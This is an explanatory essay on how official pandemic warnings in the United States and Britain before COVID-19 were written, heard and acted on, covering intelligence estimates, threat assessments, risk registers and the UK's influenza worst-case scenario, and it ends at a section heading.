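# Official pandemic warnings before COVID-19 and why preparedness lagged behind them

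## What governments knew about pandemics, and how they issue warnings

A pandemic is an epidemic that spreads worldwide, or over a very wide area, and usually affects many people. COVID-19 came to notice in late December 2019 as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan, caused by a new coronavirus, SARS-CoV-2. Countries reported about 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19, but many of them tested too little to count well, so statisticians prefer to measure excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal period. *World Health Statistics 2026*, the yearly compilation of the World Health Organization (WHO), puts excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 at 22.1 million. The figure includes people who died because the pandemic disrupted other health care.

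Many governments had listed pandemics as a risk for years before COVID-19. The Oslo peace research institute PRIO notes that European risk assessments repeatedly included pandemics while public attention was on terrorism. From 2005 until just before COVID-19, British officials described pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2005 that a severe pandemic could kill two million Americans and cut national output by 5%.

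Most of these governments were still unready. A task force of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, reported in 2020 that fewer than half of all countries had met their treaty obligations in 2018 to be able to detect and respond to outbreaks. Some rich countries were unready too. Many people in 2019 thought the United Kingdom was one of the best-prepared countries in the world. Hallett (2024), who chairs the country's public inquiry into the pandemic, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that it was "ill prepared" for any catastrophic emergency, let alone COVID-19. South Korea, which had been through an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015, was among the exceptions.

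### The outbreaks behind the plans

Planners in 2019 based their expectations on about a century of outbreaks. The table below gives Hallett's published figures, which are approximate. The case fatality ratio is the share of recognised cases that end in death. For COVID-19, the table instead gives the infection fatality ratio, which is lower because it also counts unrecognised infections.

| Outbreak | Pathogen | Deaths worldwide | Fatality ratio | Route of spread | Widespread infection without symptoms |
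|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918–20 | Influenza (H1N1) | 50 million | 2.5–10% | Respiratory | Yes |
| 1957–59 | Influenza (H2N2) | 1.1 million | 0.017–0.1% | Respiratory | Yes |
| 1968–70 | Influenza (H3N2) | 2 million | 0.1–0.2% | Respiratory | Yes |
| SARS, 2002–03 | Coronavirus | 774 | 9.6% | Respiratory | No |
| H1N1 "swine flu", 2009–10 | Influenza (H1N1) | 284,000 | 0.01–0.02% | Respiratory | Yes |
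| MERS, from 2012 | Coronavirus | 866 | 34.3% | Respiratory | Not at first; more reports later |
| Ebola, 2013–16 | Ebola virus | 11,310 | 62.9% | Contact | No |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Coronavirus | 22 million | 0.67–1.18% (of infections) | Respiratory | Yes |

Dividing the Ebola deaths by the 28,616 recorded cases gives a fatality ratio of about 40%. The higher figure probably covers only patients with a recorded outcome.

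In the first seven rows, the respiratory viruses that had gone round the world by 2019 were all influenza viruses. SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) and MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome) killed a far larger share of their patients, yet together they had caused fewer than 1,700 deaths. This pattern rested on a handful of cases and may have had an earlier exception. A coronavirus may have caused the pandemic that began in 1889 and killed about a million people.

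Hallett found that British scientists had recognised coronaviruses as a "clear and present danger", and the epidemiologist Jimmy Whitworth told her inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. He said this in 2023, when he already knew the outcome, so his testimony is weaker evidence than documents written before the pandemic.

Hallett found that SARS and MERS had made a larger coronavirus outbreak foreseeable. She so rejected the claim, made to the inquiry by several witnesses and government departments, that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an unprecedented event that no one could reasonably have foreseen. She accepted a narrower argument from Whitworth and his colleague Charlotte Hammer that it was unreasonable to expect a country to be fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen. A fair judgement of any government therefore depends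 on how much of the useful preparation it had done by 2020.

### Why influenza and coronaviruses need partly different plans

Influenza and coronaviruses both spread mainly through the respiratory route, so a plan for either needs hospital beds, protective equipment and staff. The plans differ on whether officials can hope to stop the spread. Many people carry influenza without symptoms, and one case typically follows another within a few days, so contact tracers are usually too late. Influenza planners therefore tend to assume that the virus will reach most of the population, and they focus on antiviral drugs, vaccines of a kind that manufacturers already make every year, and care for the sick.

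SARS rarely spread undetected, so health officials could find patients, isolate them and trace their contacts, which ended the outbreak in 2003. They had few other options, since no vaccine against SARS or MERS was available even in 2018. Isolation, contact tracing and other measures that limit spread without drugs or vaccines are called non-pharmaceutical interventions.

British officials built both sets of assumptions into their 2019 assessment. Their influenza scenario left out the effect of countermeasures because they considered it difficult to predict. For other new infections, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring an outbreak under control. COVID-19 fitted neither scenario. People without symptoms could spread it, as they can influenza, but countries had no vaccine for it, and its fatality ratio was several times that of the 1957 or 1968 influenza pandemics. Countries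 needed to use the tools that had worked against SARS, but on the scale of an influenza pandemic. Hallett found that British planners had not considered that combination.

### Who writes official warnings

Long-range intelligence reports look furthest ahead. The best known is *Global Trends*, which the US National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, publishes about every four years for policymakers and the public. It describes how the world may change over the next two decades or so, and no one is required to act on it.

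Annual threat assessments have a shorter horizon. The US Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, presents one to Congress. In the January 2019 assessment, the director warned that the world would "remain vulnerable to the next flu pandemic" (quoted in Dahl, 2020, *Warnings Unheeded, Again*). Congress may respond with hearings or money, but the assessment does not require it to.

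A risk register is an official list of possible emergencies, each scored for likelihood and impact. PRIO's *National Risk Assessments* dates such registers in Europe to the early 2000s, when governments began to survey disasters, industrial accidents and security threats together. The OECD's *National Risk Assessments* (2018) draws on the practice of twenty member countries. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat coordinated classified assessments with the departments responsible for each risk, and from 2008 it published an open version, the National Risk Register. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, is meant for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups.

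Registers come with some legal duties. British law requires local emergency planners and responders to identify and assess the risks in their area, and the government names a lead department for each national risk. A 2013 EU decision requires member states to send the European Commission, every three years, a summary of their risks, capabilities and priorities for the most serious cross-border dangers. These duties to assess, plan and report do not specify how many tests or masks a country must be able to supply.

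In an exercise, officials act out an emergency, often around a table, to find weaknesses in their plans. The organisers then write up the lessons, mainly for the people and departments that took part. Dahl recalls one in which outgoing Obama officials took incoming Trump appointees through an influenza pandemic. Private bodies also run exercises. In October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation simulated a pandemic of a new coronavirus. Participants largely decide for themselves whether to follow up. Hallett thought the British practice was too loose, and recommended publishing a report within three months of each exercise and producing an action plan within six.

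International panels, which bodies such as the WHO often convene after an epidemic, address all governments at once and can only advise. The International Health Regulations, by contrast, are binding. They require each of their 196 parties to maintain the capacity to detect, report and respond to dangerous outbreaks, but enforcement is weak. The external inspections that the WHO introduced after the Ebola epidemic are voluntary. The G7 group of large rich democracies promised four times to help 76 countries build the required capacities, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations task force, it did not monitor what followed.

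### The risk matrix and the reasonable worst case

Officials who compile a register usually plot the risks on a grid called a matrix, with impact along one side and likelihood along the other. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015) describes the method behind the British matrix before COVID-19. Experts first chose about 80 types of emergency that might reasonably occur in the next five years. They estimated the likelihood of each on a scale where every step meant a tenfold increase. Then they scored each from 0 to 5 for deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological effect, and averaged the five scores to get its impact.

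An average can hide an extreme score, since a hazard rated 5 for deaths and 1 for everything else would average only 1.8. The current method, described in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), bases the score on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions. Pandemics now score 5 for impact ("catastrophic") and 4 for likelihood, meaning a 5 to 25% chance within five years.

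The likelihood figure is easy to check. In 2018 a British health official briefed a new minister that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% a year, on the basis of three pandemics in the twentieth century. If each year is independent, the chance of at least one in five years is

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14,

or about 14%, well inside the present band. Over twenty years it is about 46%. A minister with a few years in office will probably never face a pandemic, while the country has nearly even odds of one within a generation.

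These scores are less certain than they look on a grid. *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, a report from the Center for Security Studies in Zurich, compared nine European countries and found notable differences in the likelihood and impact that governments assigned to hazards such as pandemics, although the countries face similar exposure. Ranking also depends on how a government combines the two scores. Swiss officials use an "expected loss value", which puts pandemics first in the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025*. Hallett agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which advised the British government in 2021 to give likelihood less weight, because nobody can estimate it with confidence for every risk, and to set priorities by impact and the state of preparation.

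Before officials can score a risk, they have to decide which version of it to score. In Britain they use a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version that excludes highly unlikely extremes. The scenario is meant for planning, and the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) repeats the standard caution that it is not a prediction. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British response to swine flu, recorded unease that people might mistake the scenario for a forecast.

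One scenario usually has to represent a whole family of risks. This saves work, and Katharine Hammond, who directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that her staff did not realistically have the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic. But the features of the chosen scenario, such as how the disease spreads and whether anything can slow it, then determine what everyone who plans from it prepares for.

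### Strategic and tactical warning

A strategic warning is notice that a kind of event is likely at some time, without a specified date or place. A tactical warning is notice that a specific event is beginning or about to begin. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) found surprisingly little consensus among American intelligence agencies on how to define warning. The distinction used here is close to the one *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) draws between the emergence of a threat that calls for action and the timing, method and target of a particular attack.

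The outlooks, assessments, registers, exercises and panel reports were all strategic warnings. Tactical warning of an epidemic comes mostly from doctors, laboratories and disease-surveillance networks, which performed unevenly in early 2020. As Dahl recounts, fear of upsetting officials in Beijing held back reports from China in the first weeks. A Canadian system built to detect outbreaks early appears to have been inactive. Two newer services, ProMED and HealthMap, were among the first in the West to report the virus. President Trump was first briefed on the virus on 23 January, and the briefer played it down. Limited spread inside the United States had probably begun by late January or early February, at levels too low for the surveillance systems to detect.

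Dahl argues that strategic warning is never enough, because leaders cannot be expected to choose among many dangers without specific, credible information. In the same testimony of January 2019, the Director of National Intelligence also warned of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. Dahl's argument is persuasive for a terrorist plot, which the police can break up within days of a good tip, but less so for a pandemic. No government can build laboratories, train contact tracers and fill warehouses in the few weeks between the first reports of a virus and its arrival. Most of that work has to start on strategic warning, and that warning was available. The Council on Foreign Relations task force wrote that the precise time and place of the outbreak were difficult to predict, but the emergence of a new respiratory virus was not.

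### Right, heard, acted on

A warning can fail in more than one way, so each case calls for three separate judgements.

One question is whether the warning was right. A mention alone deserves little credit, since a register with 80 entries will include almost any disaster that later happens. How high the document ranked the danger matters more, as does whether it described the right sort of pathogen, scale and consequences.

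For a warning to be heeded, the people with power over budgets and plans had to receive it and be ready to act on it. Dahl calls this readiness receptivity, and wrote in Just Security, an online forum, that warning has "absolutely no value" unless it reaches people willing to listen and act. Past alarms affect that willingness. Swine flu in 2009 turned out milder than a typical influenza season, and Hallett notes that alarms without due cause make people cynical about the next one.

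The last judgement is whether anyone acted on the warning. Ikani uses a similar scheme with three dimensions: analytical (was the warning accurate, clear and timely?), process (did it reach the right people?) and political (receptivity and response). She treats success on each as a matter of degree, and expects that a warning may succeed on one without succeeding on the others. Receptivity and response are worth judging separately, because a minister can believe a warning and still not pay for the remedy. Written plans are also weak evidence of action. More than sixty countries wrote national action plans after the voluntary WHO inspections, but the Council on Foreign Relations task force could see no practical effect on their core capacities when COVID-19 arrived.

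## US intelligence outlooks and threat assessments, 2000 to 2019

In January 2000 the US National Intelligence Council released the unclassified version of *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* (Noah and Fidas, 2000), a National Intelligence Estimate with a forecast to 2020. These estimates are formal reports that give the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies on one subject. The main drafters were Don Noah, an officer at the military's medical intelligence centre, and George Fidas of the Council.

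In 1996, President Clinton had called for a more focused policy on infectious disease, and the Council's chairman, John Gannon, wrote that the estimate responded to growing concern among senior leaders. Epidemiologists and other health experts inside and outside the government reviewed the text.

Much of Noah and Fidas's assessment was about AIDS, which killed about 2.3 million people in 1998. They thought it would probably be the world's deadliest infectious disease by 2020. They described how it would shorten lives, orphan children and weaken armies, and cited studies projecting that AIDS and malaria would cut the output of several African countries by 20% or more by 2010. The WHO's estimate of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic works out at about 5.5 million a year from 2020 to 2023, more than twice the AIDS toll of 1998.

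*The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* (2000) repeated the opinion of the US Institute of Medicine, an advisory body of scientists, that the next major disease threat to the country might be "a previously unrecognized pathogen", as HIV had been. Among known diseases, it expected the greatest danger from HIV/AIDS, hepatitis C, tuberculosis and new, more lethal variants of influenza. It listed 17 microbes that scientists had identified since 1973, or about one every eighteen months. None was a coronavirus. SARS, which is caused by one, appeared two years later.

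Noah and Fidas also wrote that farmers in Asia, especially in China, kept livestock and fowl close to people, which had long helped new pandemic strains of influenza emerge. Aircraft could then carry a pathogen around the world in less time than most diseases take to incubate. They added that some governments hid outbreaks to protect trade and prestige, and that an integrated global surveillance system was probably at least a decade away.

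The forecast for the next twenty years set out three scenarios and ranked their likelihood in words rather than numbers. In the least likely one, medical advances and economic growth steadily reduced infectious disease. In a more plausible but still unlikely one, microbes became resistant faster than companies could develop drugs, and AIDS reached catastrophic proportions in India, China, the former Soviet Union and Latin America. In the most likely one, the threat worsened for about a decade and then eased a little.

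This last forecast assumed that there would be no "deadly and highly infectious new disease", no catastrophic turn in the AIDS epidemic and no release of a highly contagious biological weapon. COVID-19 was the kind of new disease it had excluded. But Noah and Fidas did not include a separate scenario for a new pandemic, with a course and consequences that officials could use for planning. They noted that infectious diseases would continue to kill nearly 170,000 Americans a year, and many more if an epidemic of influenza or an unknown disease broke out.

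The analysts also expected rich countries to suffer far less than poor ones. They used a military typology of health care that ranked North America and Western Europe in the top category, partly because most people there could get good treatment. The ranking is a reasonable guide to where people die of tuberculosis or measles, which have treatments or vaccines, but a poor guide to how a country will cope with a virus that has neither. The analysts did note that past success against disease had led developed countries to relax surveillance and vaccination.

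Officials heard the estimate's warning. Its two drafters presented their findings to policymakers and non-governmental organisations in Washington in April 2000, according to the Wilson Center's meeting summary, *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* (2000). The estimate also went to President Clinton and other senior officials, according to International Information Programs' *AIDS May Be Most Serious Health Threat in Recorded History* (2001). In that text, David Gordon, the intelligence officer who oversaw the estimate, tells American heads of mission in Africa that AIDS may well fit the title's description. The University of Pennsylvania African Studies Center cites an April 2000 newspaper report that the administration had formally declared HIV/AIDS a threat to national security.

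The government was therefore receptive and responded to the disease the analysts had stressed. The estimate may not have caused the response, since senior leaders were already concerned and their concern led to both.

### The pandemic scenario of 2008

Eight years later the Council described a pandemic much like COVID-19 in *Global Trends 2025*, the fourth edition of its long-range outlook. The report used scenarios to show how forces such as climate change, ageing populations and shifts in power might combine. One scenario, on page 75, was titled "Potential Emergence of a Global Pandemic". *APARC Fellow Thomas Fingar on the U.S. Intelligence Report* (2020), from Stanford University's Shorenstein APARC research centre, reproduces the passages that the table below compares with events.

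| The 2008 scenario | COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| A new, virulent and highly transmissible respiratory illness emerges by 2025 | The disease came to notice in December 2019 |
| It probably starts where many people live close together and close to animals, as in much of China and Southeast Asia | Doctors found the first known cases in Wuhan; scientists still dispute how the virus reached people |
| A slow public health response delays the discovery that the pathogen spreads easily | Fear of upsetting Beijing held back reports in the first weeks |
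| Travellers with mild symptoms or none carry it to other continents despite limits on travel | People without symptoms spread the virus, and it probably circulated in the United States before surveillance systems could detect it |
| New waves of cases come every few months | Most countries had several waves |
| People have no effective vaccine and almost no immunity | True throughout most of 2020; regulators authorised the first vaccines at the end of that year |

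China was an obvious place to name, since Noah and Fidas had already linked its farms to new influenza strains and SARS had emerged there in 2002. It was more perceptive to combine silent spread with the lack of an adequate countermeasure, which neither of the British planning scenarios of 2019 did.

The scenario was much vaguer about timing and likelihood. The Council wrote that such an illness "could" start a pandemic, and it allowed seventeen years for one to appear. It also did not single out a coronavirus. The quoted passage describes a novel respiratory illness, which could equally be a new influenza, although Shorenstein APARC credits the report with having "warned of a coronavirus pandemic".

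The passage also looks more prominent in hindsight than it was in 2008. It was on one page of a long report, and readers at the time had no reason to single it out over the pages on climate or the balance of power. Readers went back to it in 2020 because of the pandemic.

Thomas Fingar, who chaired the Council from 2005 to 2008 and oversaw the report, told Shorenstein APARC that the scenario was not a prediction. He attributed its precision to the many specialists inside and outside the government who took part. The Council wanted policymakers to think beyond their own administration about which trends they could strengthen and which they could change. Writers with that aim have reason to make a scenario vivid but little reason to estimate its probability, which a budget official needs in order to weigh it against a more immediate danger.

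### The annual threat assessments

On 29 January 2019, Director of National Intelligence Dan Coats presented that year's threat assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee alongside the heads of five other intelligence and security agencies. The pandemic warning was in the written version, under the heading "Global Health" (ODNI, 2019).

Influenza was the only pandemic disease that ODNI named, though it also warned of an unspecified "large-scale outbreak of a contagious disease". Either could cause death and disability on a massive scale, severely damage the world economy, strain international resources and bring more requests for American help. ODNI expected outbreaks to become more frequent because of rapid unplanned urbanisation, long humanitarian crises, settlement of new land, more travel and trade, and changes in regional climate. It also noted that people and animals were living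 closer together, and that pathogens from animals had infected people.

The warning gave no probability or date. Its central claim, that the United States and the world would "remain vulnerable", was about the state of their defences. ODNI also wrote that international efforts had brought "tenuous improvements" in health security that might not be enough. Its examples were an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the return of measles and diphtheria in Venezuela and stalled progress against malaria. All of these were serious, but none threatened to close schools or fill hospitals in the United States.

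In the *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Coats, 2019), "Global Health" took up less than a page, while North Korea took up more than one. Coats cautioned that the order of topics did not necessarily indicate their importance, so the layout is a limited guide to his priorities. The remarks he planned to deliver to the senators in the short time available are a better guide.

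The *Annual Threat Assessment Opening Statement* (Coats, 2019) does not mention influenza or a pandemic. It refers to naturally occurring disease once, when it includes Ebola among the problems facing Congo's new government. Coats began with the security of the 2020 elections, then covered China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, the other regions of the world, and finally weapons of mass destruction, space, terrorism and new technology. He said it was "increasingly a challenge to prioritize which threats are of greatest importance" and referred the committee to his written statement for anything he left out.

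Neither the director, in his scripted remarks, nor the two leading senators presented a pandemic as a priority at the morning hearing transcribed in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2019). Richard Burr, the chairman, mentioned infectious disease as something that had occupied the agencies at times in the past, and asked how ready they were for a new generation of technological threats. Mark Warner, the vice chairman, focused on Russia's use of social media and China's pursuit of technology. The committee also planned a closed session that afternoon, so the public transcript may not cover everything the members discussed.

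Time magazine reported that 2019 was the third year in a row in which intelligence officials had warned that a new strain of influenza could cause a pandemic and that the United States was unprepared. Two officials who had read the next assessment, which was still classified when the magazine wrote about it, said that it contained similar language.

### Intelligence reporting in January and February 2020

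How early the agencies detected the outbreak remains disputed. According to some news accounts, US intelligence picked up signs of disease in China in November 2019, before the Chinese authorities had recognised the problem. The National Center for Medical Intelligence, a small Defense Department unit that tracks emerging diseases, denied this. The evidence is firmer from early January 2020, when news of the virus became available and, according to Dahl, the agencies began to report on it.

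In January and February, a growing number of reports went to the White House and other parts of the government. The House and Senate intelligence committees received a classified briefing in February. One official told the Washington Post that "the system was blinking red", a phrase that also appears in the 9/11 Commission's account of the summer before the 2001 attacks.

That description is hard to reconcile with the president's first briefing, on 23 January. Dahl reports that, according to the director's own office, the briefer told Trump that "the good news was the virus did not appear that deadly". The agencies may have sent many reports but still understated the danger. The official who spoke to the newspaper was also defending the intelligence agencies when Trump was already accusing them of having played down the threat.

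Dahl became more critical over time. In December 2020 he wrote that the agencies appeared to have done well in sharing what they had, and that medical surveillance worldwide had generally performed well after the initial delays in China. About three years into the pandemic, he wrote in Just Security's *Lessons from COVID-19* that the traditional agencies had done "little more than repeat publicly available information", and that medical surveillance had also failed to give leaders a warning they could act on.

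Congressional investigations appeared between the 2020 article and the later judgement. The House intelligence committee found that the intelligence agencies were not well placed to give early warning or add their own insights. A Senate committee found that surveillance by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had missed at least half of the cases entering the country in January and February. The CDC's misses led to false assurances that the virus was not spreading inside the United States. The later judgement rests on better evidence, since the 2020 article relied largely on news accounts.

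Trump learned early that the disease was dangerous, though perhaps not from his intelligence briefers. On 7 February he told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was "more deadly than even your strenuous flus". He had talked to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the day before, and Dahl suspects he was repeating what Xi had told him. Trump continued to play down the danger in public and later defended this as an effort to stay positive. More precise intelligence might therefore not have changed his conduct.

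### Whether this was an intelligence failure

Dahl argues that COVID-19 was an intelligence failure that followed the pattern of Pearl Harbor and the 2001 attacks. There were many long-range warnings before each disaster, but they did little to prevent it. Specific intelligence about the actual threat came too late or in too little detail, and leaders who could have acted were unreceptive to the warnings they received. Dahl considers leaders' unreceptiveness more important in 2020 than in 2001, because Trump was much less receptive to warnings about the virus than George W. Bush had been to warnings about Osama bin Laden.

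He does not think one president explains the outcome. Many other governments were also slow, and so were many American states and cities, whose officials make many of the most important public health decisions. Top leaders, he writes, can attend to only one problem at a time, and in January 2020 that problem was Trump's impeachment. If he is right, a more trusting president might have responded sooner but would have faced the same competition for his attention.

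Others reply that the agencies did their job by telling Congress year after year that a pandemic was a danger and that the country was vulnerable to it, and that the decision to prepare belonged to elected leaders. Coats described the agencies' duty in similar terms at the Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in 2019, saying their mission was to "seek the truth and speak the truth". Fingar also implied this division of labour when he described the 2008 scenario as an attempt to get policymakers to think ahead. If that was the agencies' job, their long-range warnings succeeded, but it is harder to say the same of their work in early 2020, when they had a specific threat to describe and the president's briefer described it wrongly.

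The disagreement is partly about what counts as intelligence. Dahl includes the disease-surveillance systems run by health agencies and international networks. A critic who counts only the spy agencies can accept his account of the missed cases and still deny that intelligence failed. The wider definition is more useful here because a government needs to know about an outbreak whichever office detects it. It also extends the blame to bodies that the spy agencies do not control, such as PREDICT, a US programme begun in 2009 to search for animal viruses that might infect people. PREDICT's funding ended in September 2019, although nobody can say whether it would have found the COVID-19 virus in time.

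The wording of the 2019 warning supports Dahl's complaint that a general warning gives leaders no place to start. The warning included no estimate of a pandemic's likelihood that a senator could compare with the risk of a cyberattack, and it listed consequences without numbers. Repetition weakened it further, because readers soon treat a sentence that appears every year as boilerplate.

But repetition without a disaster does not make a warning wrong. At the British estimate of 3% a year, the chance of three quiet years in a row is

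0.97³ ≈ 0.91,

or 91%. Three uneventful years are what anyone should expect even if the warning is accurate, so they give almost no reason to discount the fourth. A reader can make this calculation only with a yearly probability, which the 2019 assessment did not supply.

Officials could also have learned where to start from sources outside the intelligence documents. The United States had had a pandemic strategy since 2005, and federal health officials had tested their plans in exercises. The president's staff or Congress could have asked the health department, rather than intelligence analysts, for a list of needed laboratories and masks, and then funded it. The lack of a date in the warnings was therefore a weak reason to leave known gaps in the plans unfilled, although it was a good reason not to close schools in 2019.

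Most of the remedies Dahl proposes concern warning. He wants the government to restore the post of national intelligence officer for warning, which it had abolished some years earlier, and to build a global system for detecting outbreaks. He would also move the National Center for Medical Intelligence out of the Defense Department and make it independent. The House intelligence committee had concluded that the unit lacked the standing to command attention from the National Security Council or Congress because it was "sequestered away" there. These changes might have brought the president a better briefing in January 2020, but they would have done less about the shortage of tests and protective equipment.

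## The UK National Risk Register and its influenza scenario

The British warnings included a probability and an estimated death toll, both of which the American threat assessments lacked. Officials revised these figures from 2005 until shortly before COVID-19 and gave them to ministers, local emergency planners and, from 2008, the public.

The Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat compiled the first classified National Risk Assessment in 2005 and the last in 2016. The assessment covered emergencies inside the country over the next five years. From 2010, a separate National Security Risk Assessment covered broader threats, including some abroad, over the next twenty years. The secretariat merged the two in 2019 under the name National Security Risk Assessment.

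Officials first discarded the least likely risks, which in 2014 and 2016, Hallett notes, were those with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring within five years. The department responsible for each remaining risk then wrote its entry. The Department of Health, which became the Department of Health and Social Care in 2018, wrote both entries on human disease. SPI-M, a committee of epidemic modellers, recommended the influenza figures to the department, and the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens advised it on new infections.

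The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland largely copied the results. Scottish officials produced their own assessment in 2018, but their main change was to replace the British population figures with Scottish ones. Wales had no national register.

### The pandemic entry from 2008 to 2019

Gordon Brown ordered the public register soon after becoming prime minister in 2007, because he thought the government should publish assessments it had kept secret. CIDRAP News (2008), an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reported that August that officials had given pandemic influenza the highest impact of any risk in the first edition, above terrorist attacks and coastal flooding. They wrote that up to half the population might catch it and 50,000 to 750,000 people might die. They thought there was a low risk of another kind of major new disease reaching Britain.

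The register also listed the government's antiviral stockpile and vaccine contracts, neither of which would help against a coronavirus. The government had bought enough oseltamivir (Tamiflu) to treat a quarter of the population, and the first vaccine doses were due four to six months after a new flu strain emerged.

Later editions changed little. By 2015 the estimate of possible deaths from pandemic influenza was 20,000 to 750,000, and officials expected a new infection other than influenza to reach about 2,000 people and kill about 100. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) still gave pandemic influenza and emerging infectious disease separate symbols on the risk matrix. In the foreword, the minister for resilience, Caroline Nokes, wrote that the country had "an enviable reputation for resilience". Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017),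 on a national influenza exercise, noted that pandemic influenza remained at the top of the register. The next public edition came out in 2020, after COVID-19 had arrived.

The classified entries contained more detail and gave most prominence to the upper figure. In the Department of Health's *Influenza type disease (pandemic)*, the entry for 2014, officials supposed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of the sick would die. For a population of 60 million, this gives

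60 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 750,000 deaths.

They put the chance of such a pandemic at about 1 in 20 over five years, because only one of the previous century's four pandemics, the one in 1918, had been as deadly. They cautioned that very high rates of illness and death were relatively unlikely to occur together. Local planners were to prepare for up to 300,000 deaths nationwide over fifteen weeks, or about 3,000 in an area of 700,000 people.

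The table below shows the worst-case figures that Hallett collected from the last three assessments before COVID-19.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: people ill | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

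The rise to 820,000 came from a more recent population figure, not a new view of the danger. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic*, the 2019 entry, officials applied the same two percentages to a population of 65.6 million.

The wide range for emerging disease in 2016 covers several kinds of outbreak. The Department of Health's *Emerging Infectious Diseases* estimated 200 deaths from a respiratory infection like SARS, 200 to 300 from a disease carried by insects and 50 from one spread through food. For a more severe but less likely version, it used the Black Death, which killed about 60% of Europe's population. It included no scenario between a few hundred deaths and the loss of most of the country's population.

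The same entry contains reasoning that could have led to one. It describes a new infection arising abroad as "highly probable" and says the infection could reach Britain before anyone identified it. It adds that a respiratory pathogen "could spread widely", given how easily influenza does. But it also says that an outbreak like that of MERS in South Korea would have less effect in Britain, because of different cultural attitudes and better infection control in hospitals. The entry gives the whole assessment a low confidence rating, and its likelihood score is 4 in the heading but 3 in the explanation.

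The Department of Health's *Risk assessment template* (2018), apparently a step towards the 2019 assessment, used as its worst case an outbreak like South Korea's, which the department had dismissed two years earlier. In South Korea, 186 people had fallen ill and 38 had died. The template acknowledged that a new airborne disease could spread from person to person in a sustained way, but it still assumed that most of the deaths would occur within one region and that hospital infection control would be the main defence.

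### Three per cent a year and 750,000 deaths

When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first-day papers included a note on pandemic influenza from Clara Swinson, the department's director general for global and public health. She described pandemic influenza as the government's highest risk, estimated the likelihood of a pandemic in any given year at 3%, and put deaths in the reasonable worst case at 750,000. She added that the department had contingency plans and a programme of work to keep them up to date.

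If the chance of a pandemic is 3% a year, the chance of at least one is about 26% over ten years (1 − 0.97¹⁰) and 46% over twenty.

A reader of the note could easily combine its two numbers, which describe different events. The 3% covers an influenza pandemic of any severity. Two of the twentieth century's three, in 1957 and 1968, killed roughly 5,000 and 37,500 people in the United Kingdom. The 750,000 deaths belong to a pandemic as lethal as that of 1918. Multiplying the two gives

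0.03 × 750,000 = 22,500

expected deaths a year, which is far too many. In the Department of Health's *Pandemic Influenza*, the classified entry in force when Hancock took office, officials put the chance of the severe version at about 1 in 20 over five years. This is roughly 1% a year, so the severe version contributes

0.01 × 750,000 = 7,500

expected deaths a year. They gave milder pandemics, with deaths in the tens of thousands, a 15% chance over five years. These would add perhaps one or two thousand deaths a year. The corrected total is less than half of what the note seems to imply.

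In 2019 the Department of Health and Social Care distinguished more clearly between the severe scenario, with a yearly chance of 1 to 2%, and any influenza pandemic, with a yearly chance of 3 to 4%. It rated its confidence in these figures as high. It also estimated deaths for three variations. A virus that killed 10% of the sick would cause 3.28 million deaths. Mass treatment with antivirals might reduce deaths in the main scenario from 820,000 to 328,000. For a moderate pandemic like those of 1957 and 1968, the department assumed that 32.5% of people would fall ill and 0.2% of those would die, and gave a total of 65,600 deaths. Those percentages give about 42,600. The published total matches an illness rate of 50%, which someone probably carried over from the main scenario.

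### The scenario and the actual deaths

By June 2023, the UK had officially recorded 225,668 deaths involving COVID-19, a little over a quarter of the 820,000 in the 2019 scenario. Officials had deliberately left the effect of countermeasures out of that scenario, whereas the UK responded to COVID-19 with lockdowns and, from the end of the epidemic's first year, vaccines. The lower death toll therefore does not show that officials exaggerated.

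A rough estimate of COVID-19 without either is possible from the figures in Hallett's report. She puts the infection fatality ratio at 0.67 to 1.18% and the share of people who eventually caught the virus at more than 90%. In a population of 67 million,

67 million × 0.9 × 0.0067 ≈ 400,000

and

67 million × 0.9 × 0.0118 ≈ 710,000.

The range is crude, because an uncontrolled epidemic might have ended before it infected nine in ten people, while overwhelmed hospitals would have raised the fatality ratio. Still, it suggests that the influenza scenario was about the right size for the COVID-19 pandemic, even though the pathogen was different. The emerging-disease scenario, which officials had modelled on coronaviruses, was more than a thousand times too small.

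### One pandemic scenario and a missing plan

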